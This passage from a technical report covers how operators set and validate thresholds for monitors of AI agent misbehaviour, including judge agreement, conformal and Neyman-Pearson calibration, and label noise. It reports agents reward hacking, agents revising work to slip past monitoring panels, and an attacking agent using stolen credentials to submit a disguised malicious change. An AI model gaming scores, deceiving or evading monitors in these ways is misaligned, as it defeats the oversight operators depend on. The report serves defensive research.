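|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues, all 1,258 runs | Record of the run, public and hidden scores | Judges agreed on 93.6%, kappa 0.87 |
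| Prasad and colleagues, 420 runs of one task | Same | Judges agreed on 86.4%, kappa 0.52 |
| Prasad and colleagues, 25 cases, mostly chosen as hard | Same | Each judge matched the human label on 19 |
| Huang and colleagues, flag or clear | Final code and reported score | Kappa 0.82 and 0.76 in two experiments |
| Huang and colleagues, four labels | Same | Kappa 0.63 and 0.60 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Task, transcript and outcome | 36% accuracy against human labels |

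Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement is misleading when misbehaviour is rare, because two judges that each flagged one session in 1,000 at random would agree on 99.8% of sessions.

The task with a kappa of 0.52 used random data, so an honest agent could do no better than guess. The judges had to decide when a score above 50% was more than luck, and they used different cutoffs. GPT-5.4 flagged 88 of the 420 runs and Claude flagged 49, but they had only 41 of these in common. They agreed on 86% of runs mainly because both cleared most of them, and chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement.

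Finer distinctions also reduce agreement. Huang and colleagues had judges label each submission as a hack, an attempted hack, honest or uncertain. The judges agreed well on whether to flag a submission, but less well on which label to give it. An operator who wants to respond differently to attempted and successful misbehaviour should expect those labels to be less reliable than the decision to flag.

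Two judges can agree often and still be wrong. Prasad and colleagues compared two judges with human labels in 25 cases. The judges agreed with each other in 23, and the human disagreed with both of them in five of those. The researchers deliberately concentrated on difficult cases, so the 76% does not estimate the judges' general accuracy. Neither does the kappa of 0.87. Both judges saw the hidden scores, which nearly reveal the answer, and an operator monitoring real traffic has nothing comparable.

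The panel in the study by Huang and colleagues flagged none of 102 honest submissions and missed 33 of 505 confirmed hacks, a miss rate of 6.5%. But a second panel of language models had done the confirming, with more evidence. Any hack that both panels missed dropped out of the count altogether. If there were m of these, and the 505 labels are correct, the true miss rate is

(33 + m) / (505 + m)

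With 50 such cases it would be 15%. Nobody knows what m is, but language models appear to share blind spots. In another experiment, agents repeatedly revised their work to get past the panel, and 56 hacks succeeded. A different panel, with no members in common, also passed 44 of them. These were unusually hard cases, so the overlap on ordinary ones is probably smaller, but a second judge that reads the same evidence is still a weaker check than it appears.

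The judge that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse than chance. It labelled a few dozen runs from 26 tasks, three times each. By majority vote, it missed 65% of the reward hacking and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so an alert was evidence that a run was honest. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough evidence, but that can't fully explain the result, because a judge without evidence should score about 50%. The low score may be partly bad luck in a small sample. Otherwise, the judge must have relied on misleading cues or defined reward hacking differently from the annotators.

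The result also doesn't hold for every collection, since monitors that read only transcripts caught nearly all the reward hacking in METR's MALT dataset. But evidence from outside the transcript seems to help. The full BenchShield system also uses records of what happened on the host computer. On a different set of runs, it gave no verdict in 12.5% of cases and was right in 96% of the rest.

### METR's warnings about its own analysts

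METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the Hugging Face transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers checked what they could but had to take much of it on trust.

Some of the errors were plain mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR took some time to notice errors like these and expects that others remain.

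The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository, under an innocent-sounding description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. In a follow-up review, a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Such errors depend on the case, since an agent with a persuasive excuse gets a more lenient label, and a second opinion from the same model can make the label worse.

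METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had deliberately deceived it. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, so they were partly reviewing copies of themselves. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected them. Prasad and colleagues tested whether their judges were more lenient towards models from the same company and found no significant effect. However, the agents they judged were taking shortcuts in data analysis, without coordination comparable to that in the Hugging Face attack.

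METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its analysis agents made. It also says that it could not have carried out a similar investigation in the time it had without AI.

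## Setting a threshold with few confirmed examples

An operator may have only ten confirmed cases of misbehaviour, but the example deployment produces more than 140,000 harmless sessions a day. The usual solution is to set the threshold from harmless sessions alone. The operator chooses a tolerable false positive rate, finds the lowest threshold that stays within it, and accepts the resulting recall. The tolerable rate depends on workload, so an operator with a million sessions a week who can handle 1,000 false alerts a week needs a rate of about 0.1%.

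Setting a threshold so that most ordinary inputs pass is a practice older than monitors for language models. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) studied monitors that reject an image classifier's likely mistakes. They found that earlier work gave only vague advice to let a high proportion of ordinary images through. They first tried choosing the threshold with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but in 116 of 864 experiments this gave a monitor that rejected every test image. They attribute this to the unbalanced mix of examples. If 90% of the examples in a tuning set are mistakes, flagging everything gives a precision of 90%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.95, which few real thresholds can beat.

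The false positive rate doesn't depend on how many bad examples the operator collected. Fixing it also makes comparisons between monitors fair, because any monitor can catch more by flagging more. Mishra and colleagues therefore set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless requests as the model itself refused, before comparing recall.

### The quantile rule

To hold the false positive rate to a target α, an operator can proceed as follows:

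1. Collect n harmless sessions that played no part in training the monitor.
2. Score each session. If the monitor scores single actions, use the highest score in the session.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Set the threshold just above the kth score.

*SwarmReconGuard* (2026), which describes a detector for groups of agents that jointly scout a network, uses this rule with 299 harmless streams of web traffic and a target false-alert rate of 1%. That gives k = 297, so two of the 299 streams score above the threshold. A new harmless stream is equally likely to take any of 300 places in the ranking, and three of those places are above the 297th score, so its chance of a false alert is 3/300, or 1%. The paper claims this rate only for one decision per complete stream, on streams of comparable length, and does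 not claim that it will hold in production at every scale.

With too few harmless sessions, k is larger than n and the rule gives no threshold. A target of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless sessions, and with exactly 999 the threshold is just above the highest score.

The rule can also fail when scores are tied. Suppose a language-model monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10, and 0.3% of harmless sessions score 10. The operator can then keep the false positive rate to 0.1% only by never raising an alert. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of early warnings that an agent is about to fail, reports this problem. With a target false positive rate of 10%, 25 of its 48 test runs raised no alerts because too many successful sessions in the calibration set had reached the highest risk level. The method worked on one benchmark, where a run with a false positive rate of 8.8% caught 84% of the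 failures. A monitor with finer scores is less likely to have this problem.

### A limit that holds with 95% confidence

The quantile rule keeps the false positive rate within its target only on average over many possible calibration sets. An operator normally has one set, and if the sessions in it happen to have unusually low scores, the threshold will be too low. With 299 streams and a threshold just above the 297th score, the true rate has a 42% chance of exceeding 1%. With 999 sessions and a target of 0.1%, the true rate has a 37% chance of exceeding the target and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. In the example deployment, 0.3% would mean about 3,000 false alerts a week instead of 1,000.

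Tong, Feng and Li (2016) demonstrated the problem by simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 artificial datasets and, for each, chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the harmless examples in it. The true rate of false alarms was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several splits of the data, did no better.

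Their solution follows the Neyman-Pearson approach to statistical testing, which puts a firm limit on one kind of error and then makes the other as small as possible. The operator chooses the limit α and also δ, the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Imagine the score that exactly a share α of all harmless traffic exceeds. A threshold just above the kth calibration score is too low only if at least k of the n calibration sessions fall below that imagined score. Each session does so with probability 1 − α, so the binomial distribution gives

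chance that the true rate exceeds α ≤ Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j sessions from n. The operator uses the smallest k that brings this sum down to δ or less.

The strictest choice is k = n, a threshold just above the highest score in the calibration set. The sum is then (1 − α)ⁿ, so the method can work only if

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

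Setting a threshold that keeps the false alarm rate at or below 0.1% with 95% confidence requires at least 2,995 harmless sessions. With 2,994, even a threshold set at their highest score does not give that confidence. A limit of 1% requires 299 sessions, and a limit of 0.01%, the rate at threshold C, requires 29,956.

The table shows how many calibration sessions may score above the threshold when the target is 0.1%.

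| Harmless calibration sessions | Quantile rule | Neyman-Pearson, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | No valid threshold |
| 2,995 | 1 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 |

Using only the minimum sample lowers recall. With 2,995 sessions and a threshold just above the highest score, the true false positive rate averages 0.033%, a third of what the operator was willing to accept. In the example deployment, that rate falls between those of threshold B, which has 70% recall, and threshold C, which has 40%. With 100,000 sessions, the operator can set a lower threshold, with a false positive rate closer to the accepted limit and higher recall. Harmless sessions are easy to collect, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at the minimum.

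The sessions must be independent. Gao tested a probe on browser agents whose sessions came from shared task templates, and therefore counted each template once. That left 23 harmless templates for calibration, but even a 10% limit on the false positive rate requires 29, so Gao set no threshold. Gao also reported no false positive rate, because a monitor that never raises an alert has a rate of zero regardless of its quality. The sessions must also be correctly labelled as harmless, although *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) gives a version of the Neyman-Pearson rule that allows for labelling errors.

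### Conformal risk control and upper confidence bounds

Schirmer and colleagues apply both kinds of guarantee, on average and with high confidence, to monitors that score a language model's output while the model is still producing it. Let F(t) be the share of the n harmless calibration sessions that raise an alert at threshold t. Their first method, conformal risk control, chooses the lowest t for which

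n/(n + 1) · F(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term counts the next session as a false alert to allow for the limited sample size. With 9,999 sessions and a target of 0.1%, up to nine of them can raise an alert, since (9 + 1)/10,000 = 0.1%.

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces the method and shows that it is the same as the quantile rule when each error is a simple yes or no. The method also covers errors that come in degrees, such as the share of a session's harmless actions that a monitor blocks. It requires that the error never increase as the threshold rises, but precision can move in either direction, so an operator can't use the method to guarantee a precision of, say, 50%.

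The guarantee again holds only on average. In one test, the researchers set the threshold for a model that marked growths in medical images so that it would miss at most 10% of the affected area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it missed more than 10% on many individual splits.

The second method uses an upper confidence bound. It chooses the lowest t for which

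U(t, n, δ) ≤ α

where U is a figure, calculated from F(t) and n, that lies above the true false positive rate with probability at least 1 − δ. This gives the same sort of promise as the Neyman-Pearson rule. Schirmer and colleagues recommend it where a single violation is costly and calibration data are plentiful.

They tested both methods on wrong solutions to maths problems and on harmful content in conversations. They compared the methods with "e-valuators", more complicated monitors that learn how scores typically change over the course of good and bad outputs.

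- **False alarms.** Both methods kept the false positive rate within its target on every dataset. One of the two e-valuators exceeded targets of 5% and 10% on solutions written by a weaker model.
- **Recall.** Conformal risk control caught more than the upper confidence bound, whose thresholds are stricter. Recall depended heavily on the underlying score. It was close to 100% on a dataset for which the researchers had a specially trained classifier, and stayed below 80% on another where they used a general-purpose one.
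- **Delay.** On the maths problems, the simple thresholds flagged wrong solutions about halfway through. The e-valuators caught more of them, but much later.

When the researchers replaced the maths verifier's scores with the model's own confidence in its words, which requires no extra computation, recall at a false positive rate of about 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%, so a well-chosen threshold cannot make up for a weak score. The comparison used target false positive rates from 5% to 50%, and in the example deployment even 5% would mean about 50,000 false alerts a week. The results therefore support the method but give little indication of its recall at 0.1%.

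Both methods assume that calibration sessions and live sessions are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, no one could tell from the scores which were which. The high-confidence version also assumes that the sessions are independent. On AgentDojo, Gao calibrated a probe on 100 independent harmless cases, with 95% confidence that its false positive rate would be at most 8.9%. On new tasks from the same benchmark, the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.7%, and a version that also used the text flagged 20%. If both sets of cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alerts would have been below 0.2%. The calibration was correct for the original tasks, but the new tasks differed enough to break exchangeability. Live traffic can also drift away from the calibration set after launch.

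### What ten cases reveal about recall

Suppose the operator sets a threshold using harmless sessions, then tests it on ten confirmed cases of misbehaviour, and the monitor catches eight. The 95% confidence interval for recall runs from roughly 44% to 97%. If the true recall were 44%, the monitor would catch eight or more of the ten only about 2.5% of the time, and if it were 97%, it would catch eight or fewer about as rarely. In the example deployment, with its 100 misbehaving sessions a week, the monitor could be missing anywhere from 3 to 56 of them.

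The interval narrows slowly as cases are added. It is 66% to 90% when a monitor catches 40 of 50 cases, and 76% to 83% when it catches 400 of 500. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, measured on 52 actions, has an interval of roughly 8% to 30%. These intervals assume independent cases that resemble the misbehaviour in live traffic, so they are too narrow for transcripts from a single incident.

An operator who also uses the ten cases to choose the threshold will overestimate recall. If the threshold is just low enough to catch eight of them, the chance of catching a new case of the same kind is 8/11, or 73%, by the ranking argument used for the quantile rule.

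An operator can also choose a threshold that guarantees recall instead of the false positive rate. Schirmer and colleagues do this by applying their two formulas to the misses among known bad outputs. By the same sample-size formula, to be 95% confident of a recall of at least 90%, an operator needs 29 confirmed cases and a threshold low enough to catch them all. Catching ten out of ten would support only a recall of at least 74% at the same confidence. This method doesn't limit the false positive rate, which was high in their experiments whenever they allowed few misses. Because misbehaviour is so rare, few operators could tolerate that many false alarms.

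Some of the confirmed cases may not matter, because catching a harmful request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway (Karne, 2026, *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*). In the main comparison, Karne set seven monitors to flag 1% of harmless requests. Each caught a larger share of the harmful requests that the model refused than of those it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. Most of the monitors still had an AUROC above 0.85. Karne attributes this gap in catch rates to models and monitors relying on some of the same cues, so that they tend to overlook the same requests. Lowering the thresholds to flag 10% of harmless requests narrowed the gap but did not close it.

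An operator should measure recall on the requests that the model would answer, which leaves far fewer examples. Karne took 647 harmful requests from public benchmarks and tried each one eight times. The model answered only 60 of them at least once. If a monitor caught half of those 60, the confidence interval for its recall would be 37% to 63%. Karne studied single chat requests. For agents, the closest equivalent to a refused request is probably an action that another safeguard, such as a permission check, would have stopped.

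### Which harmless traffic to use

Two collections of ordinary traffic can give quite different thresholds. Karne calibrated the seven monitors on 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, after removing conversations marked as toxic. The thresholds set to flag 1% of these messages flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of messages from a second collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, filtered the same way. With 10,000 messages, chance would explain an error of only about 0.2 percentage points, so the traffic itself must differ. The WildChat sample was 46% English and the LMSYS sample 79%, and 28% of the LMSYS messages contained placeholders for personal details. Karne doesn't establish whether either difference was the cause.

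To flag only 1% of the LMSYS messages, the monitors needed thresholds that flagged between 0.2% and 0.5% of WildChat, and this lowered recall. WildGuard, one of the better monitors, missed 258 of 344 harmful requests that the model would answer, up from 177. An operator who calibrates on traffic that is too easy will get two or three times as many false alerts as planned, and one who calibrates on traffic that is too hard will miss misbehaviour unnecessarily.

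The best data for estimating a monitor's false positive rate is the operator's own recent traffic, in its natural proportions. Public collections are a poor substitute, particularly for agents, because they contain chat messages and no tool calls. Even with the right traffic, the average rate can be acceptable while one group of users gets many false alerts. In Gao's AgentDojo test, a monitor that read only the text had a false positive rate of 2.7% at its stricter setting. Both of its false alerts came from tasks involving Slack, the workplace messaging service, where the rate was 14%. Two alerts are too few to prove a pattern, but they justify checking the rate separately for each tool or team.

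### Honest failures as hard cases

A calibration set that includes only agents doing their jobs well leaves out many of the sessions a monitor is likely to get wrong. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether monitors confuse reward hacking with honest failure. Agents had to match customer orders to delivery records and could see a score based on the share of orders marked complete. An agent could raise the score without doing the work by dropping required orders from its list or marking them complete without evidence. Kezendirane labelled each run by replaying it, checking for these actions and recalculating the score with their effects undone, so the labels didn't depend on anyone's reading of a transcript.

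The main test used 60 runs by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They included 14 attempts at reward hacking, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Some of the honest failures had high scores too, because the agent had recorded wrong quantities in good faith.

| Monitor | Attempts caught | Honest failures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first instructions | 13 of 14 | 20 of 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second instructions | 4 of 14 | 0 of 35 |
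| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, second instructions | 9 of 14 | 1 of 35 |

Rewording the small monitor's instructions reduced false alerts but increased misses, much as moving a threshold would. Gemini, the more capable model, achieved a better trade-off. Under the second instructions, it caught 9 of 14 attempts, five more than the small model, and flagged only one of 35 honest failures. These samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 39% to 84% for recall and 1% to 15% for the false positive rate on honest failures. Even if a monitor flagged none of the 35, the 95% upper bound on that rate would be about 8%.

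These recall figures also cover only the two kinds of cheating that the instructions mentioned. In scripted runs, Gemini caught all 10 examples of those but none of 30 examples of a third kind, in which the agent raised its score by completing orders that nobody had asked for. Gemini usually described the extra work correctly but judged it innocent.

Under the first instructions, the small monitor also flagged four of the nine honest successes. In a larger set of runs by another agent, it flagged 48% of 162 honest failures and 35% of 113 honest successes. An operator who calibrated it only on successful sessions would have underestimated how often it flags honest work.

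The size of the error depends on how common failures are. Suppose 5% of an operator's harmless sessions are honest failures, and a threshold flags 2% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 0.2%, twice what a calibration set of successful sessions would suggest. But if the operator overcorrects and fills half the calibration set with failures, the same threshold appears to flag 1.05% of harmless sessions, and the operator will raise it much further than necessary. The calibration set should contain failures at the rate they actually occur. A larger collection of failures is still useful as a separate test of how the false positive rate would change if they became more common.

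## What wrong labels do to error rates and thresholds

The rules for setting a threshold from harmless sessions assume that every session in the calibration set is harmless, and a recall figure assumes that the confirmed cases are real. But any large collection will contain some wrong labels. If the operator knows roughly how often labellers make each kind of mistake, simple formulas give the direction and size of the resulting shift in an error rate or threshold. These formulas all assume that mistakes fall at random within each class, which is often untrue of labels for AI misbehaviour.

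### Fixed error rates for each class

In the class-conditional noise model, labellers mark a share *a* of real misbehaviour as harmless and a share *b* of harmless sessions as misbehaviour. Every session in a class is equally likely to be mislabelled, so the model treats labellers as no more likely to miss subtle sabotage than to miss a deleted database.

Take a session whose true probability of being misbehaviour, given what the monitor reads, is p. It can receive the label "misbehaviour" in two ways: it is misbehaviour and the labeller recognises it, or it is harmless and the labeller makes a mistake. The probability of that label is therefore

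q = (1 − a)p + b(1 − p) = (1 − a − b)p + b

A monitor trained to predict these labels learns q instead of p. An operator who wants an alert whenever p is at least t has to use

noisy threshold = (1 − a − b)t + b

Suppose the operator wants to see every session with at least a 1% chance of misbehaviour, but labellers miss 30% of real misbehaviour and wrongly label 2% of harmless sessions as misbehaviour. The threshold on q, the probability that a session is labelled as misbehaviour, should then be 0.68 × 1% + 2%, or 2.68%. A 1% threshold would flag every session, because q is never below 2%, even for a session that is certainly harmless.

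When t is small, a mistake about b matters much more than a mistake about a. If b is really 2.5%, the threshold of 2.68% flags sessions with a true probability as low as 0.27%, and if b is 2.7%, it flags every session. If a is really 50% instead of 30%, the same threshold corresponds to a true probability of 1.4%, which most operators could accept.

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives the shift for a wider family of label errors. If the only goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, t is 50% and the noisy threshold is (1 − a + b)/2. This is still 50% when a and b are equal, so the threshold doesn't need to move. But at t = 1%, with both error rates at 2%, the threshold has to move to 2.96%.

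The shift applies to monitors whose scores are probabilities learned from the noisy labels. A language model that gives suspicion scores from 1 to 10 has not learned from those labels, so its scores do not shift, although its measured error rates still change.

### Why comparisons between monitors can survive

As long as a + b is below 1, q rises whenever p rises, so wrong labels leave the ideal ranking of sessions unchanged. Menon and colleagues show that AUROC comparisons survive for a related reason. Let c be the share of sessions labelled harmless that are really misbehaviour, and d the share labelled misbehaviour that are really harmless. Then

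noisy AUROC = (1 − c − d) × true AUROC + (c + d)/2

AUROC compares one session from each labelled group. If both labels are right, the monitor ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC implies. If one label is wrong, both sessions belong to the same class, and either is equally likely to rank higher. If both are wrong, correct rankings count as errors and errors count as correct. The measured AUROC averages over these cases and is a linear function of the true AUROC, so the better monitor still scores higher.

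Suppose a test set has 1,000 misbehaving and 1,000 harmless sessions, with a at 30% and b at 2%. Two monitors with true AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90 would have measured AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.80. The better monitor still ranks first, but both look much worse than they are, and the unrounded gap between them shrinks by about a quarter.

With a realistic base rate, the measured gap between a better and a worse monitor nearly disappears. If labellers with those error rates labelled a week of sessions from the example deployment, they would label 20,068 as misbehaviour, of which 70 would be real. Monitors with true AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.90 would have measured AUROCs of 0.5017 and 0.5014, and chance typically moves each figure by about 0.002. Measured recall at threshold B would be 0.34%, when true recall is 70%. The measured false positive rate would be 0.102%, close to the true rate of 0.1%, because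 almost all sessions labelled harmless are harmless.

Menon and colleagues also prove that the threshold that minimises balanced error, the average of the false positive rate and the miss rate, can be found without knowing the noise rates. They show that this is true of no other measure under arbitrary noise of this kind. But balanced error is a poor goal when misbehaviour is rare. It is 5.5% at threshold A, 15% at B and 30% at C, so minimising it means choosing A, which produces 10,000 alerts a week.

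A more useful comparison sets two monitors to raise the same number of alerts. Among those alerts,

number labelled misbehaviour = (1 − a − b) × real cases + b × alerts

The last term is the same for both monitors, so the one with more labelled cases among its alerts can be expected to have caught more real cases. The operator can tell which monitor is better without knowing a or b, but needs them to work out how much better it is.

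### Misbehaviour in the harmless pool

Operators usually build a calibration set by collecting ordinary sessions that nobody has complained about. Suppose a pool of 100,000 such sessions contains 100 cases of misbehaviour. The operator sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of the pool, which is 100 sessions, and at that threshold the monitor catches 80% of misbehaviour. So 80 of the flagged sessions are misbehaviour and 20 are harmless. The actual false positive rate is 20 out of 99,900 harmless sessions, or about 0.02%, a fifth of the 0.1% the operator intended.

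In general, if the threshold flags a share α of the pool and the monitor's recall on the hidden cases is r,

true false positive rate = (α − c·r) / (1 − c)

The threshold is too strict whenever r is larger than α, which is true of any monitor that does better than chance on the hidden cases. The operator stays within the limit on false alerts but loses recall. This loss can be severe, because the monitor can't flag more hidden cases than the total number of flags allowed, so r can't exceed α/c. If 1% of the pool is misbehaviour and the target is 0.1%, even a perfect monitor can catch at most 10% of cases like those in the pool.

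If the monitor catches none of the hidden cases, the true rate is the target divided by (1 − c), which is only slightly higher. With one bad session in 1,000, a target of 0.1% gives a true rate of 0.1001%.

If the base rate is as low as in the example deployment, using raw traffic as the pool does little harm at a target false positive rate of 0.1%. With one session in 10,000 misbehaving and 70% recall, the true rate is 0.093%. Contamination matters more as the target gets stricter, and at a target of 0.01% and 40% recall, the true rate is 0.006%.

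### Cleaning the pool without spoiling it

Using a classifier to remove suspicious sessions from the pool creates the opposite error if the classifier resembles the monitor, because it also discards the harmless sessions that the monitor is most likely to flag. Suppose the two rank sessions identically, and the cleaning step discards the 0.5% of harmless sessions ranked most suspicious. A threshold that flags 0.1% of the remainder then has an actual false positive rate of about 0.6%. In the example deployment, that is 6,000 false alerts a week instead of 1,000, and the operator could not detect the error from the cleaned pool.

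In *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025) measured both errors. They added unusual images to pools of ordinary ones and set thresholds by the quantile rule, with a target false positive rate of 1%. In one version they left the pool alone. In another they automatically removed as many of the highest-scoring items as they had added unusual images. In a third they looked up the true labels of the 50 highest-scoring items and removed only the real outliers. The table gives the resulting false positive rates, averaged over six datasets.

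| Outliers in the pool | Pool left alone | Top scores removed automatically | Top 50 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

When 5% of the pool was contaminated, removing all the contamination would have nearly doubled the number of outliers caught, and checking 50 items achieved most of that gain. Checking 50 randomly chosen items instead, and calibrating on those alone, caught no outliers, because a 1% target requires at least 99 harmless items.

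Under the theory behind the targeted check, reviewers should examine no more than about α times the number of items in the pool. For the pool of 100,000 sessions and a 0.1% target, that is 100 sessions, or 25 hours of work at 15 minutes each. Reviewers would find and remove the 80 real cases at the top, leaving only 20 in the pool. A new threshold that flags about 100 sessions would then flag at least 80 harmless ones, and the actual false positive rate would rise from 0.02% to between 0.08% and 0.1%. Few other uses of 25 hours of reviewing would improve the threshold as much.

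Bashari and colleagues took the checked labels from the datasets, so those labels were correct. If human reviewers removed harmless sessions by mistake, they would reintroduce some of the error from automatic cleaning. The effect is small if they wrongly remove one or two of the 20 harmless sessions, and larger if they treat anything strange as misbehaviour.

### When reviewers confirm false alerts

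Reviewers' mistakes matter more when their verdicts are used as the record of what the monitor caught. Suppose reviewers recognise 90% of real misbehaviour (their sensitivity) and clear 95% of harmless alerts (their specificity). Threshold A produces 90 real alerts and 9,999 false ones in a week. Reviewers confirm 81 of the real ones and about 500 of the false ones, so only 81 of the roughly 581 confirmed cases are real.

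| Threshold | Alerts | Real | Confirmed by reviewers | Confirmed and real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,089 | 90 | 581 | 81 |
| B | 1,070 | 70 | 113 | 63 |
| C | 140 | 40 | 41 | 36 |

At threshold A, the monitor's precision appears to be 5.8% but is actually 0.9%. Reviewers have the same error rates at every threshold, but 14% of the alerts they confirm at A are real misbehaviour, compared with 88% at C. The difference arises because a smaller share of the alerts at A are real, just as most of a good monitor's alerts are false when misbehaviour is rare.

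These figures also make a looser threshold look better than it is. Moving from A to B appears to lose 81% of the misbehaviour (468 of 581 confirmed cases), but it actually loses 22% (20 of 90 real cases). An operator who trusted the confirmations would probably keep A, and might loosen it further, because every extra batch of harmless alerts would add more false confirmations.

The operator can work backwards from the confirmations:

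real cases = (confirmed − (1 − specificity) × alerts) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

At A this gives (581 − 504) / 0.85, or about 90. But if the reviewers' specificity were 94% and the operator believed it was 95%, they would confirm 681 alerts and the formula would give 208 real cases. An error of one percentage point would more than double the estimate. The correction is much more reliable at B and C, where reviewers have fewer false alerts to mislabel. The operator has to measure sensitivity and specificity separately, through an audit.

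### Adjusting the Neyman-Pearson threshold

A Neyman-Pearson threshold keeps the false positive rate below a limit with a chosen level of confidence. Yao, Rava and colleagues, in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, correct it for mislabelled examples on both sides. Their correction is the amount by which the measured false positive rate overstates the true one:

overstatement = c / (1 − c − d) × (flagged share of labelled misbehaviour − flagged share of labelled harmless sessions)

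The procedure has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the sessions labelled harmless to supply candidate thresholds, and other sessions from both groups to estimate the correction.
2. For each candidate, calculate an upper limit on the measured false positive rate, using the same binomial formula as the ordinary method.
3. Subtract the overstatement, or nothing if it comes out negative.
4. Choose the lowest threshold at which the result is within the target.

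In the pool with one bad session in 1,000, the measured false positive rate is about 0.08 percentage points too high. If recall stays at 80% and we ignore sampling error, the operator could set a threshold that flags about 0.18% of the pool and still have a true false positive rate of 0.1%.

Yao and colleagues tested the adjusted method on 4,601 emails, corrupting the labels so that 5% of each labelled group was wrong. They required the filter to block at most 10% of genuine emails, with 90% confidence, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with each of four classifiers. The ordinary method exceeded the limit in at most 0.4% of runs, far fewer than the 10% of runs that 90% confidence allows, but it missed between 15% and 31% of the spam. The adjusted method exceeded the limit in 8% to 10% of runs and missed between 12% and 23% of the spam.

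The operator has to supply c and d, and overstating them makes the method break the limit more often than allowed. When Yao and colleagues entered 7% as the share of each group that was wrong, instead of the correct 5%, the method broke the limit in 22% to 24% of runs. In a simulation, the same overstatement broke the limit in 14% of runs with 200 examples from each group and in 46% with 2,000, because more data shrinks the safety margin for chance but doesn't correct the noise estimate. Even with estimates that were right on average, the method broke the limit in about 20% of runs, twice the allowance, because the estimates were too high in about half of the runs.

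Underestimating the share of bad sessions in the pool keeps the false positive rate below the target and still corrects part of the error. If one session in 1,000 is bad but the operator is sure only that at least one in 2,000 is, the adjusted threshold flags about 0.14% of the pool. The true false positive rate rises from 0.02% to 0.06%, which recovers about half of the drop caused by the contamination. An estimate of one in 500 would raise the rate to 0.18%, nearly twice the target.

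Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, present a newer method that tries to estimate the noise rates from the noisy labels. They first show that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose a monitor flags 64% of the sessions labelled misbehaviour and almost none of the others. Its recall could be 64% if the labels are perfect, or 80% if a fifth of the misbehaviour labels are wrong, and the flag rates would be the same in both cases.

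Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the log-odds of misbehaviour are a weighted sum of measured features. An algorithm then alternates between estimating the probability that each item truly belongs to each class and refitting the weights and noise rates. In one simulation, 5% of the labels in each group were wrong and the limit on the false positive rate was 5%.

| Method | False positive rate | Miss rate |
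|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the noise | 1.7% | 46% |
| Yao and colleagues, noise rates known | 3.9% | 32% |
| Yao and colleagues, bounds only | 1.6% | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 5.0% | 28% |

The comparison in the third row may be unfair to the older method, which appears seriously flawed there. The formula Zhang and colleagues print for the bounds always gives zero noise, and with those bounds the adjustment does nothing. In a similar simulation, Yao and colleagues found that bounds fairly close to the truth recovered more than half of the loss.

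The newer method also gives a weaker guarantee. Its false positive rate may exceed the target by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels. When the assumed relationship between the classes was wrong, the rate was about 6% in some tests with a 5% limit. An excess of that size may be acceptable for a 5% target, but with 10,000 labels 1/√n is 1%, ten times a target of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues say their estimates can be used in the older procedure instead, which restores its stronger guarantee. For a monitor with a very low target, a cautious lower bound on the noise seems safer than either set of estimates.

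### Conformal methods with noisy labels

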